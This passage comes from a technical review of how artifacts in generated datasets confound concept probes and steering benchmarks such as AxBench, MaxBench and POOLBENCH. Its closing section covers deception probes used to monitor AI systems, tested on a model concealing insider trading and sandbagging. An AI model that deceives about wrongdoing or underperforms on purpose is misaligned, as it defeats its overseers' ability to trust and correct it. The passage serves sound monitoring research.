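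The concepts also share their negatives, which saves money. The training set has 36,216 examples. Each of the 500 concepts has 72 positive examples, for a total of 36,000, which leaves only 216 negatives for all the concepts. Computing difference-of-means vectors from this data therefore means subtracting nearly the same average every time. Whatever distinguishes GPT-4o mini's prose from Gemma's would then become part of every concept's vector.

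The hard negatives are a partial check on this. GPT-4o mini wrote them too, so a probe that detected only that GPT-4o mini wrote a text would misclassify them as positives and score lower. They appear only in the test data, though, so they can reveal a bad vector but not improve it.

### Prompting wins

AxBench measures detection by AUROC on the generated test texts. For steering, the model responds to ten ordinary instructions per concept while a method tries to make it include the concept. GPT-4o mini gives each response 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three,

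score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any of them is 0. A fluent, relevant response with an awkward mention of the concept gets 3 / (1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5, and one that leaves out the concept gets nothing. For methods with an adjustable strength, Wu and colleagues tried 14 settings, chose the best one on five of the instructions and reported its score on the other five.

These are some of the average results:

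| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
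| Word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering, and the SAEs did badly at both detection and steering. The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAEs, which shows why detection and steering need separate tests.

On AxBench, a classifier that counted words came within 0.03 AUROC of the best detector. Wu and colleagues included it because generated text has statistical biases that such a classifier can use. Some of its success may have another source, since many of the concepts, such as references to rental services, are largely a matter of vocabulary. Either way, a method can get a high AUROC on AxBench without using anything the model computes from the words.

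### Descriptions that don't fit their features

AxBench tests an SAE feature on texts written to match its description. If the description is wrong, the feature gets a low score for failing to detect something it never represented. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this at least partly explains the SAEs' poor results.

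Bad descriptions seem to explain much of the SAEs' poor performance at detection. Using the training labels instead of the descriptions to pick the best feature for each concept raised the average AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917. The SAEs often had a much better feature for a concept than the one whose description supplied the concept. But this did not improve steering, so bad descriptions can't fully explain the poor results there.

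Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to give the features better names. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where people tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature and tag, they checked whether the feature was active on a larger share of the tokens in posts with that tag. They required at least 50 posts per tag, dropped features that seemed to have little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. With these names and AxBench's scoring, the features from several forums steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in the original paper, though not as well as prompting. A random sample of 100 features with their Neuronpedia descriptions did badly, much as in the original results.

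The comparison with LoRA favors the SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the original paper, which tested it on the original concepts. Prompting improved on the Stack Exchange tags, possibly because they are simpler, and LoRA might have improved as well. Part of the SAEs' gain also came from using better features, since the selected ones steered better than random ones even under their old descriptions. The experiment shows that some SAE features steer well and that AxBench's list is a poor way to find them, but not that SAEs would match LoRA if both were steering toward the same concepts.

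Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Steerable by Design* while building a language model that people can steer through SAE features. They started with 65,536 features from an SAE for a Gemma 3 model, kept 16,261 after filtering by frequency and quality, and combined these into groups. They then tried to choose the right groups for a behavior by comparing written descriptions. The resulting combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to the one they calculated from labeled examples, so the descriptions were almost no help. A correction learned from other concepts raised the similarity to 0.41.

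A wrong feature description undermines conclusions about SAEs more than it undermines the dataset. GPT-4o mini wrote examples to fit the description "rental services", and they can be good examples of that concept even if the feature responds to something else. Researchers who use the texts to train probes have more reason to worry about vague descriptions and about who wrote the negative examples.

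### GPT-4o mini as writer and judge

GPT-4o mini wrote the positive examples, the hard negatives and many of the original descriptions. It also wrote the prompts for the prompting baseline and scored all the steered responses. It might therefore give higher scores to responses that express a concept the way it would.

The results don't suggest that GPT-4o mini is simply biased toward methods trained on its own writing. The linear probe was trained on GPT-4o mini's examples and steered worse than the SAEs, which were not. Another method, which learns a steering vector directly from those examples, scored only 0.026. A subtler bias toward the prompting baseline is harder to rule out, because prompting scored highest and GPT-4o mini wrote the prompts.

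Jørgensen and Hansen checked the judge for mistakes and found several responses that matched the intended topic but received 0 points for it. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so each such mistake reduces it to 0. They also had a small group of Danish undergraduates rate responses. The students were somewhat more generous than the judge on some of the scores. The trial showed no clear sign that the judge favored one method over another, but it was too small to settle the question.

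One example in the original paper also appears to have the wrong scores. The concept is "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences", and the instruction asks for an explanation of natural selection. One strongly steered response describes sunshine, laughter and picnics but never discusses natural selection. Its printed scores are 0 for the concept and 2 for following the instruction, which seems backward. The example before it has the same three scores, so this may be a copying error rather than a mistake by the judge.

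Wu and colleagues had the judge explain each rating before giving a number, which worked much better than asking for the number alone. They also found that a single combined rating was unreliable, because the judge tended to overlook a missing concept if the response followed the instruction.

### Reuse beyond Gemma

Jørgensen and Hansen used AxBench's scoring with their own concepts, while Castillo and colleagues cite its main result as background. In *MetaSteer*, Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) used AxBench's generated texts. They trained small adjustments to a model's attention weights on pairs of preferred and rejected responses from Concept16K and a second version of it, then tested the result on AxBench and two other benchmarks.

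The experiments also offer some evidence on whether concepts taken from Gemma's SAEs suit other models. Prompting scored 1.05 and 1.24 on two Gemma models, 0.97 and 1.32 on two Llama models, and 1.35 and 1.53 on two Qwen models. Gemma had no obvious advantage, which makes sense because the descriptions are in plain English, which any capable model can follow. Concept16K may still be biased in what it omits, since researchers can't use it to discover concepts that another model has but Gemma's SAEs did not find.

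MetaSteer beat prompting on AxBench with all six models. With a small Llama model, for example, it scored 1.62 against 0.97 for prompting. It also won with all six on a test of steering between languages, though mostly by smaller margins. On a test of personality traits, where both methods scored close to the maximum, it won with only three of the six. The method clearly learned something that carries over to other tasks, but some of its larger lead on AxBench may come from training on text generated by the same process as AxBench's, even though the training and test concepts were different.

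The scores that Jafari and colleagues report are not comparable with those of Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues calculated the harmonic mean of the three ratings for each response and then averaged the results. Jafari and colleagues' totals match the harmonic mean of the three *average* ratings, which is never lower and often much higher. Suppose one response gets 2, 2 and 2, and another gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the rest. The first method averages harmonic means of 2 and 0 to get 1. The second averages the ratings to 1, 2 and 2, which have a harmonic mean of 1.5. This difference probably explains much, and may explain all, of the increase in the score for prompting Gemma-2-2B, from about 0.7 in the original paper to 1.05 here.

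### MaxBench

AxBench treats every concept as present or absent. This works poorly for a concept like "animals", because a steered model that mentions dogs in every response would get full marks. *MaxBench*, by Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026), none of whom had worked on AxBench, extends the scoring to concepts with many possible values. It adds an entropy-based diversity score, which is lowest when every response names the same animal and highest when the responses are spread evenly over many animals and categories, such as mammals and birds.

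They also replaced the thousands of automatic descriptions with six concepts chosen by hand: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. GPT-5 wrote 100 sentences for each value of a concept, such as "The country that contains the Great Pyramid of Giza is Egypt". The researchers removed the last word of each sentence and recorded the activation just before it. The missing word was among the tested models' top five guesses at least 70% of the time. A different model, Qwen-3.6-27B, judged the steered responses.

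*MaxBench* is therefore a useful test of AxBench's main result, since it uses a different writer and judge, hand-picked concepts, and models from three families. On the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B, prompting scored 0.98, while the best method, a version of difference of means that uses several directions at once, scored 1.59. Prompting was usually best on the larger models. SAEs again did poorly, scoring 0.99 on Gemma-3-1B. The original ranking of prompting above SAEs does not seem to depend on the use of GPT-4o mini or Neuronpedia's descriptions, though it may not hold for very small models.

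The judge is still related to one of the four tested models, since both come from the Qwen family. The six concepts are also unusually easy to define. Anyone can check whether a response names a country, whereas ambition can be expressed in too many ways to list. Appapogu and colleagues gave up most of AxBench's coverage to get better control over their data.

### Pairs designed to hide the label

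Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to keep incidental clues to the labels out of their generated examples. For their ambition dataset and similar ones on investigation, democracy and envy, GPT-4o wrote both the positive and the negative examples, which removes the authorship clue found in AxBench. Sentence structure should not be a clue either, because both members of a pair follow the same template. They also varied the content by changing the setting every five examples, using settings such as sports, politics and music.

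GPT-4o then labeled all the texts again, using a separate prompt. The researchers kept a pair only if one text received a positive label and the other a negative one. This removes pairs in which GPT-4o failed to follow its writing instructions, provided that it labels those texts correctly. It also removes examples that are too ambiguous for GPT-4o to label as intended, so the remaining ones probably contain clearer cases of ambition than ordinary writing does.

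Even with these precautions, a probe could usually detect ambition from the words alone. Trained on the average of the model's initial token embeddings, which contain no information about context, it was right 87% of the time. A probe on the last token reached about 92% at the model's final layer. As with AxBench, this may be because ambitious people use different words. For example, in the pair about followers, "aim to reach a million" sounds ambitious in any context.

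As a control, the researchers shuffled the training labels, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50%. They take this as evidence that the probe relies on a meaningful connection between activations and labels. But accuracy would also fall if the probe relied on an artifact, because shuffling destroys every connection between the texts and the labels, including unintended ones.

The most interesting test uses 50 longer stories per concept, all written by a language model. Each story has three ten-sentence paragraphs joined by two transition sentences, and the concept appears only in the transitions. On average, the last-token probe's output rose above 0.5 in those two sentences and fell back afterward, so the probe can detect where a concept appears in a longer text as well as classify isolated examples.

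A probe on the running average of all activations did not show this pattern, and Abdelwahab and colleagues conclude that the model detects concepts using more than a collection of words. This comparison does not rule out the simpler explanation, because averaging over a whole story would dilute the signal from two sentences even if individual words carried all of it. A better comparison would average the initial embeddings within each sentence.

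They acknowledge the dataset's limits. One model produced all the examples with the same prompts, and the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, so the reported accuracy may not hold for other texts. They read samples to see whether the pairs followed their templates but did not check this systematically, and subtler patterns may still reveal the labels. The hand labels used to check GPT-4o came from students, and some of the examples were quite subjective. Researchers could test whether the accuracy holds for other texts by having people write a few hundred new examples from the same definition of ambition and running the existing probes on them.

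## Experiments that change the dataset and keep the model fixed

When two papers find different vectors for the same concept, the cause may be the model, the method or the examples. Researchers can isolate the effect of the examples by changing only the dataset. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) does this with an image network that sorts photos into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and corn fields. It explains the network once with labels from ADE20k (19,733 images) and once with labels from Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are part of Broden, so papers that use Broden mix the two.

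### A hockey arena without ice

They tried three methods. The first fits a linear model that predicts the network's choice of scene from the concepts in the photo, with a penalty that keeps the list of concepts short. These concepts had the largest weights for three of the scenes:

| Scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
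| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

An explanation can include only concepts that the dataset labels, so the explanations were bound to differ somewhat. But both datasets label dogs, and dogs seemed important for recognizing corn fields only in the explanation based on Pascal.

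The second method was network dissection, which matches single units to concepts. It gave 123 units a name from each dataset. The two names were very different for 60 of these units according to the main text, and for 69 according to the appendix. Unit 239, for example, was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Only 7 of the 69 units passed the method's threshold for both of their names, so units that respond to two unrelated concepts explain few of the disagreements.

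For the third method, concept activation vectors, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained one vector per dataset for each of 32 fairly common concepts. The vectors worked well within their own datasets, with average AUROCs of 0.92 for ADE20k and 0.88 for Pascal. But the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for a concept was only about 0.08. It was 0.267 for "ceiling" and −0.024 for "rock". Random directions in this layer's 512 dimensions typically have cosines within about 0.04 of zero, so most of these pairs were little more aligned than random directions.

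It would help to know the cosine between vectors from two halves of ADE20k, because a classifier's weights can vary a lot from sample to sample even when its scores do not. Some of the disagreement may therefore be unrelated to the choice of dataset.

Pascal and ADE20k differ a great deal. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, while ADE20k's show the whole room. To measure how well each collection suited the network, Ramaswamy and colleagues retrained only the network's last layer on the collection's images, using the network's own predictions as labels. The retrained layer reproduced 75.7% of the predictions with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. This layer could use everything in the network's activations, so an explanation limited to the concept labels should do worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues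 recommend datasets that resemble the model's training data, but admit that few labeled collections exist. They also tested these methods on only one network.

Another of their results suggests how a vector can work well without representing its concept. They compared how easily linear classifiers learn concepts and scenes, using a measure that adjusts for how rare each one is. The scene "bathroom" scored 43.3 and the concept "bathtub" scored 11.1, so a "bathtub" classifier could do quite well by detecting bathrooms.

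### When an artifact beats the concept

If 95% of a dataset's positive sentences end in a period and only 5% of its negative ones do, the rule "ends in a period" classifies 95% of the sentences correctly. On a dataset where half of each class ends in a period, the same rule classifies 50% correctly.

A probe can rely on the period rule even if the activations also contain the concept. Suppose they contain a signal for the concept that is correct 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to punctuation. The best way to combine the two clues is to weight each by the logarithm of its odds of being correct, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the period and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the concept. Because the period has the larger weight, the probe follows it whenever the clues disagree. The probe therefore gives the same answers as the period rule, scoring 95% on the original data and 50% on the balanced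 data.

The probe's AUROC on the balanced data would be 0.70, because the concept still affects how the probe ranks examples, even when it doesn't change the probe's answer. If researchers retrained the probe on the balanced data, it would score 90%. A probe's failure on new data is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks the concept.

Real datasets contain clues this strong. *Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) examines datasets for telling AI-written text from human writing. On three subsets of papers from the preprint server arXiv, four formatting features alone separated the classes with AUROCs of 0.943 to 0.997. Standardizing the format removed those clues, but other collections had a clue that no cleanup could remove. The classes in those collections differed in average word length, and word counts separated them almost perfectly.

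Researchers can also look for such clues inside the model. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a sentiment probe back to the internal features that contribute to it. The most informative feature responded almost identically to positive and negative texts, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than its sentiment.

### Probes that never saw the concept

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be when it learns the wrong thing on purpose. They used an image network called ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from Broden. For horses, the procedure was:

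1. Train an ordinary probe on 50 images with horses and 50 without.
2. Run it on more images without horses until it has mistaken 50 of them for horses.
3. Train a second probe to separate those 50 mistakes from ordinary images without horses.
4. Test both probes on the same 100 images with horses and 100 without.

The second probe has no horses among its positive examples, yet across the 148 concepts such probes averaged 74%, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine of 0.62, while the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a cosine of 0.44.

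Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from things that accompany the concept. This is plausible, but the experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The second probe's positive examples are images that scored high on the first probe, so its vector will tend to point the same way whatever the first probe relied on. For example, a good horse probe might mistake donkeys for horses, and a probe trained on those donkeys would then do well on horses. Some of the supposed mistakes may also contain the object, since Broden's labels have errors. The experiment is more convincing as a warning about accuracy, which differed by only 7 points between probes trained with real examples of the concept and probes trained with none.

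Their pictures of what the probes respond to are also evidence of misleading clues. The "car" probe responded to roads and vegetation, and the "building" probe often used the upper corners of the image, perhaps to check for sky. To remove such clues, they subtracted from the ordinary vector **v** the part that lies along the deliberately wrong vector **w**:

**v** − (**w** · **v**)**w**, where both vectors have length 1.

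For cars, this made the roads and vegetation much less prominent. It could also remove part of the concept if the wrong vector contains some of it.

The ordinary probes had partly captured their concepts. A small step along the "dog" vector raised the network's output for dog breeds about 70% of the time, compared with close to 50% for most other classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues recommend judging probes by their accuracy on hard examples, by how well the regions they use match the object's outline, and by whether their answers stay the same when the image is changed. Probes that gave a feature the same weight everywhere in the image generally did better on these measures, as did probes trained on the outlines.

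### Control tasks

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, using the activations only to identify the input. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied part-of-speech tagging, in which a classifier labels each word as a noun, a verb or one of 43 other types. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. "Run" might always be an adjective. No language model has a reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorize them word by word. The measure is

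selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on the real task, but the large neural network can memorize nearly anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes at the time, did not reliably help.

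Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about the model. Linear probes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but their selectivity was 26.0 and 31.4, respectively. The first layer may seem better at grammar only because words are easier to identify from it.

Critics objected to the control task itself. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but has only one tag in the control task. A probe can do as well as possible on the random tags by memorizing them, so the two tasks differ in more than randomness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags and so looked unselective, although other tests suggested that it learned less by itself than the other probes did. The paper questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone, because the probe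 has to recover each word from the model's activations. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a measure based on how compactly the labels can be transmitted to someone who already has the activations.

Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present selectivity as a standard check, writing that high selectivity means that the "representation genuinely encodes the target property". This overstates what high selectivity shows, because random labels, like the shuffled ones in the ambition experiment, are uncorrelated with the dataset's artifacts as well as with the concept. In the earlier example, the rule "ends in a period" scores 95% on the real labels and about 50% on random ones, so it has a high selectivity of about 45 points even though it only detects punctuation.

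Researchers can control for an artifact if they know which one they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning and trains probes to predict which ones will help when copied into another run. Earlier steps help more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's control tasks shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. A probe that detects only position would score equally well on the true and shuffled labels. The probes scored higher on the true labels, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so they must use something besides position.

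The same method would expose the period rule. Shuffling the labels separately among sentences with and without a period leaves 95% of those with a period labeled positive, so the rule still scores 95% and its selectivity falls to zero. But even a perfect probe, scoring 100% on the real labels, would have a selectivity of only 5 points, so the test can detect little beyond the rule. Collecting balanced examples is better when an artifact is this strong.

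### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline requires no guess about which artifact to look for. The usual choice is a classifier based on TF-IDF, which counts how often each word appears and gives rare words more weight. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) turns the comparison into a formula:

contribution of the activations = best probe score − strongest baseline score.

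The baselines include always predicting the most common label. By this rule, a probe's score is evidence that the model contains the information only to the extent that it exceeds every baseline. Taking the probe's best score across many layers gives it an advantage over the baselines, unless researchers choose the layer using separate data.

Probes sometimes perform only slightly better than classifiers based on word counts. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) tests probes for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On responses from Google's Gemma-3-12B, TF-IDF reached AUROCs of 0.97 for factual questions and 0.91 for opinions, and the probes beat it by only 0.01 to 0.03. On a Llama model, their advantage was 0.03 to 0.08. Word counts also came close to the best detectors on AxBench.

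Other probes clearly outperform their baselines. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a text described with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF and 54.5% for a probe on the model's initial token embeddings. The extra 9 points must come from how the model processes the words in context.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) compares four text-only classifiers for unsafe requests. The best one uses sequences of 3 to 5 characters, so counting whole words does not always give the strongest baseline.

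Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) ran one of the more thorough comparisons in *Structured but Silent*. They tested whether a model's activations reveal what a user's request calls for before the model starts to answer. Each request has three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it would change something in the world, such as by making a booking. They trained on 1,600 requests and tested four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a prediction as correct only if all three labels were right, so guessing would succeed one time in eight.

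They also wrote 220 requests with misleading wording. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 USB-C cables, and the question is how many cables the report lists. The title suggests a live inventory, but the answer is in the request.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading wording |
|---|---|---|
| Probes, four models | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Single words and word pairs | 83.3% | 38.6% |
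| Words plus short runs of letters | 86.0% | 35.9% |
| Sentence embeddings from a separate model | 84.1% | 37.3% |

The probes outperformed the baselines on both tests, and their lead grew from at least 6 points to about 20 when the wording was misleading, so they evidently use more than the surface clues available to the baselines. But their own scores also fell by more than 30 points, so they use some of those clues too. Language models wrote and screened the misleading requests, and Choo and colleagues describe the test as targeted and say it does not cover every kind of shortcut.

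Text-only classifiers are useful for building datasets as well as for judging probes. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write high-stakes and low-stakes conversations. Their first attempts relied too much on particular words, so they generated situations before conversations. They also used a word-count classifier to find and remove examples whose labels were obvious from words like "minor" or "trivial".

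It is easy to read too much into a probe beating a text-only baseline. A model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently good reader could work out from the text anything the activations contain about it. The sycophancy paper says its probes captured structure "not recoverable from text alone", but its experiment can only show that TF-IDF didn't recover it, and a stronger text classifier might close the gap.

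The baseline must also include all the text the model has processed when the probe is applied. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene in a situation. Before the model reasoned, probes did only modestly better than a classifier trained on the prompt. Afterward they did substantially better, and the paper infers that the model had come to represent more about its decision. But by then the model had written out its reasoning, which the classifier was not given. A baseline trained on both the prompt and the reasoning would show whether the activations contributed anything beyond the text.

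### Correlations of a known size

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences from a grammar so that they could set how strongly concepts were correlated, which nobody knows exactly in natural text. Each of their 382,884 training sentences is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment, and domain (such as news or science). They then correlated pairs of values, for example by making positive sentences more likely to be about science, and trained new probes and SAEs at each level of correlation while keeping the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, the same.

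If two yes-or-no concepts are each present in half the examples, a correlation of ρ between them means that their labels agree in a fraction (1 + ρ)/2 of the examples. The labels agree in 50% of examples when ρ is 0, 75% when it is 0.5, and 100% when it is 1. In the period example, punctuation matches the label in 95% of sentences, which is a correlation of 0.9.

Mueller and colleagues scored each probe by the correlation between its output and the true label, then averaged the scores over the concepts. The average changed little until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached about 0.5, then began to fall. In theory, a few examples in which the concepts differ are enough to separate them, but most methods failed to make full use of those examples.

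The 0.5 figure is a useful warning level, but it comes from two fairly small models and a grammar with only four varying concepts. Real texts vary in many more ways, and several weak correlations could add up. Still, the figure suggests that a dataset can be useful without being perfectly balanced. A dataset with the period problem would be far outside the safe range. If 60% of positive sentences and 40% of negative ones ended in a period, the correlation would be 0.2, and the dataset would probably be fine.

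Probes did much better than SAEs at identifying known concepts. Most SAE features were sensitive to only one concept, but when Mueller and colleagues steered with those features, they usually changed several concepts at once, even if the SAE's training data had no correlations between concepts. Removing the correlations that mislead a probe therefore doesn't ensure that an SAE trained on the dataset will learn features suitable for changing one concept at a time.

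### The effect of software defaults

The same texts can also produce different vectors if the software processes them differently. To get a single vector for a passage, a researcher has to combine or choose among the activations of hundreds of tokens, a step called pooling. Many researchers use only the last token's activation. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules on 17 concepts and three models, using 37,693 passages, most of them 300 to 500 tokens long. A second comparison kept the passages and varied the method for turning activations into a concept vector.

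| Choice | Option | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Hierarchical, the best rule | 0.780 |
| Pooling | Average of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Pooling | Last token | 0.764 |
| Pooling | First token | 0.502 |
| Vector | Difference of means | 0.737 |
| Vector | Logistic regression | 0.731 |
| Vector | Main direction of variation (PCA) | 0.706 |
| Vector | RepE, a method that normalizes each pair | 0.591 |

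The last-token default scores 0.016 below the best rule on average, and 0.042 to 0.113 below it for concepts of medium difficulty. The gap may also be larger for long texts than for the single sentences in many concept datasets, because the last token of a 400-token passage can be far from the relevant words. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that last-token probes did consistently poorly on conversations.

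Agarwal reports that the method of building the vector matters roughly nine times as much as pooling. That ratio compares the gap between the best and worst vector methods, 0.147, with the gap between the best pooling rule and the default. The best and worst pooling rules differ by 0.278, though the worst is hardly a serious option because it uses the first token, a marker that opens every text. The two most common vector methods, difference of means and logistic regression, differ by only 0.006, so pooling matters more to a researcher choosing between them.

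The scores are modest because they average over very different concepts. Six concepts, including academic tone and bureaucratic language, scored above 0.90 with nearly every sensible rule. Five others, including causation and hedging, averaged around 0.4. The way Agarwal built the examples probably explains much of this split. For five of the six high-scoring concepts, the positive and negative passages come from different datasets. The bureaucratic passages, for example, are US bills, and their counterparts are Yelp reviews. Agarwal chose separate sources to stop probes from using the source as a clue, but the source now predicts the label perfectly, so a probe can score well by separating bills from reviews without detecting bureaucratic language.

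For the five hard concepts, each positive passage is paired with a negative one, which is the same passage rewritten without words such as "because". Agarwal describes the scores on these concepts as near chance and concludes that the models do not represent them well enough at the chosen layers. But the score for causation is 0.39, which is too far below chance (0.5) to be bad luck with about 1,400 training passages, so something must be making the probes systematically wrong.

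One possible cause is the five-fold testing, which trains a probe on four fifths of the passages and tests it on the rest. A passage and its rewrite have nearly the same activation but opposite labels, so if one is in the training part and the other in the test part, the probe has learned the wrong answer for the test passage. Splitting the data so that each pair stays together would show whether this happened. Two other concepts built from rewrites scored above 0.7, so pairing alone does not always ruin the result.

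The benchmark also contains a software fault, which Agarwal discloses. One of the 19 rules was supposed to select tokens by grammatical role, but the parser found no matches in any passage, so the program averaged all the tokens instead. It gave no error message, and the rule's score was a respectable 0.770. The only clue in the results is that the rule's scores match those of plain averaging to four decimal places in all three models.

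## Truth and deception probes tested on other datasets

A probe that relies on an artifact should fail on data where the artifact no longer matches the label. Researchers can check for this, without guessing what the artifact is, by testing the probe on datasets that other people built in other ways. They have probably done this most with truth and deception probes, partly because a probe that detected every kind of lie would help people monitor AI systems.

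### How to read a transfer table

In a transfer test, researchers collect several datasets for one concept, train a probe on each, and test every probe on every dataset. They put the scores in a table with a row for each training set and a column for each test set. The diagonal cells show how well each probe does on new examples from its own dataset, and the remaining cells show how well it transfers to the other datasets.

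The fairest comparison for any cell is the diagonal cell in the same column, which shows how well a probe does on that test set when trained on the same dataset. For example, if a probe trained on statements about cities has an AUROC of 0.70 on movie reviews, and a probe trained on the reviews themselves reaches only 0.72, then the transfer is nearly perfect and both scores are low because the reviews are hard to classify.

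An AUROC far below 0.5 means that the probe ranks most of the new examples backward, so the feature it uses has the opposite relation to the label in the new dataset. Multiplying every score by −1 would fix the ranking, but only labels from the new dataset can show that this is necessary.

*Rift* (2026) tests probes on lies about geography, science and history, with 12 facts for each subject, and reports an AUROC of 1.0 whenever a probe is trained on one subject and tested on another. However, every lie came from a prompt that proposed a "fiction game", while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. A probe that detected only the game would get the same scores, as the paper acknowledges. Transfer between datasets is evidence only about the ways they differ, and these differed in subject matter but not in format.

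### From number comparisons to Spanish words

Marks and Tegmark found that probes transferred between datasets with much less in common. They trained probes on "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons of numbers and tested them on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. The probes were over 95% accurate on the 13- and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models. The two datasets share almost no vocabulary, so a telltale word can't explain the result. Probes on the 7-billion-parameter model transferred less well, and its activations for the number statements clustered by superficial details, such as whether the statement contained "eighty".

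A probe might still be detecting plausible text rather than truth, since language models are trained to predict the next token. To test this, Marks and Tegmark made a control dataset of 10,000 texts that state no facts. Each ends in either the most likely next token according to a Llama model or the 100th most likely. Probes trained on these texts did well on the Spanish statements, where a statement's probability and its truth have a correlation of 0.95. They did worse than chance on some datasets where the correlation is negative. For example, the model ranks France as the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", but France makes the statement false. The truth probes must therefore use something besides plausibility. Marks and Tegmark concede that it could be a property closely related to truth, such as being commonly believed.

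*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) describes a larger test of about 1,500 probes for Llama-2-13b-chat, covering eight training methods, 18 datasets and ten layers. The datasets came from three papers and included movie reviews, news topics and school science questions. In the middle and late layers, 36% of the probes reached over 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the test dataset itself. The probe that generalised best reached 92.8% of that accuracy on average.

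These percentages overstate the probes' performance, because guessing also "recovers" much of the best probe's accuracy. If the best probe for a yes-or-no dataset is right 95% of the time, guessing recovers 50/95, or 53%, and a probe that recovers 80% is right 76% of the time. If the best probe is right only 60% of the time, guessing recovers 83%. When readers raised this problem, the author replied that the best accuracies had looked sensible but were not in the post. The datasets also clustered by source paper. Each paper used its own prompt format, so the probes had probably learned something about format as well as truth.

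*Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports the most influential result on deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. Each training example is a simple fact that the researchers supply as the model's reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researchers leave out the last five tokens, so the probe is trained on "The blue whale is the" without the next word, "largest" or "smallest". Since the text used for training is identical under both instructions, the probe can only learn the effect of the instruction.

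Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested such probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in more realistic situations, where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a test (sandbagging). The AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999, although the training examples look nothing like these situations. However, the probes sometimes fired on completely honest responses, a weakness the AUROCs don't show. Later work found that they often flagged fiction and role-play.

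### How the word "not" can reverse a probe

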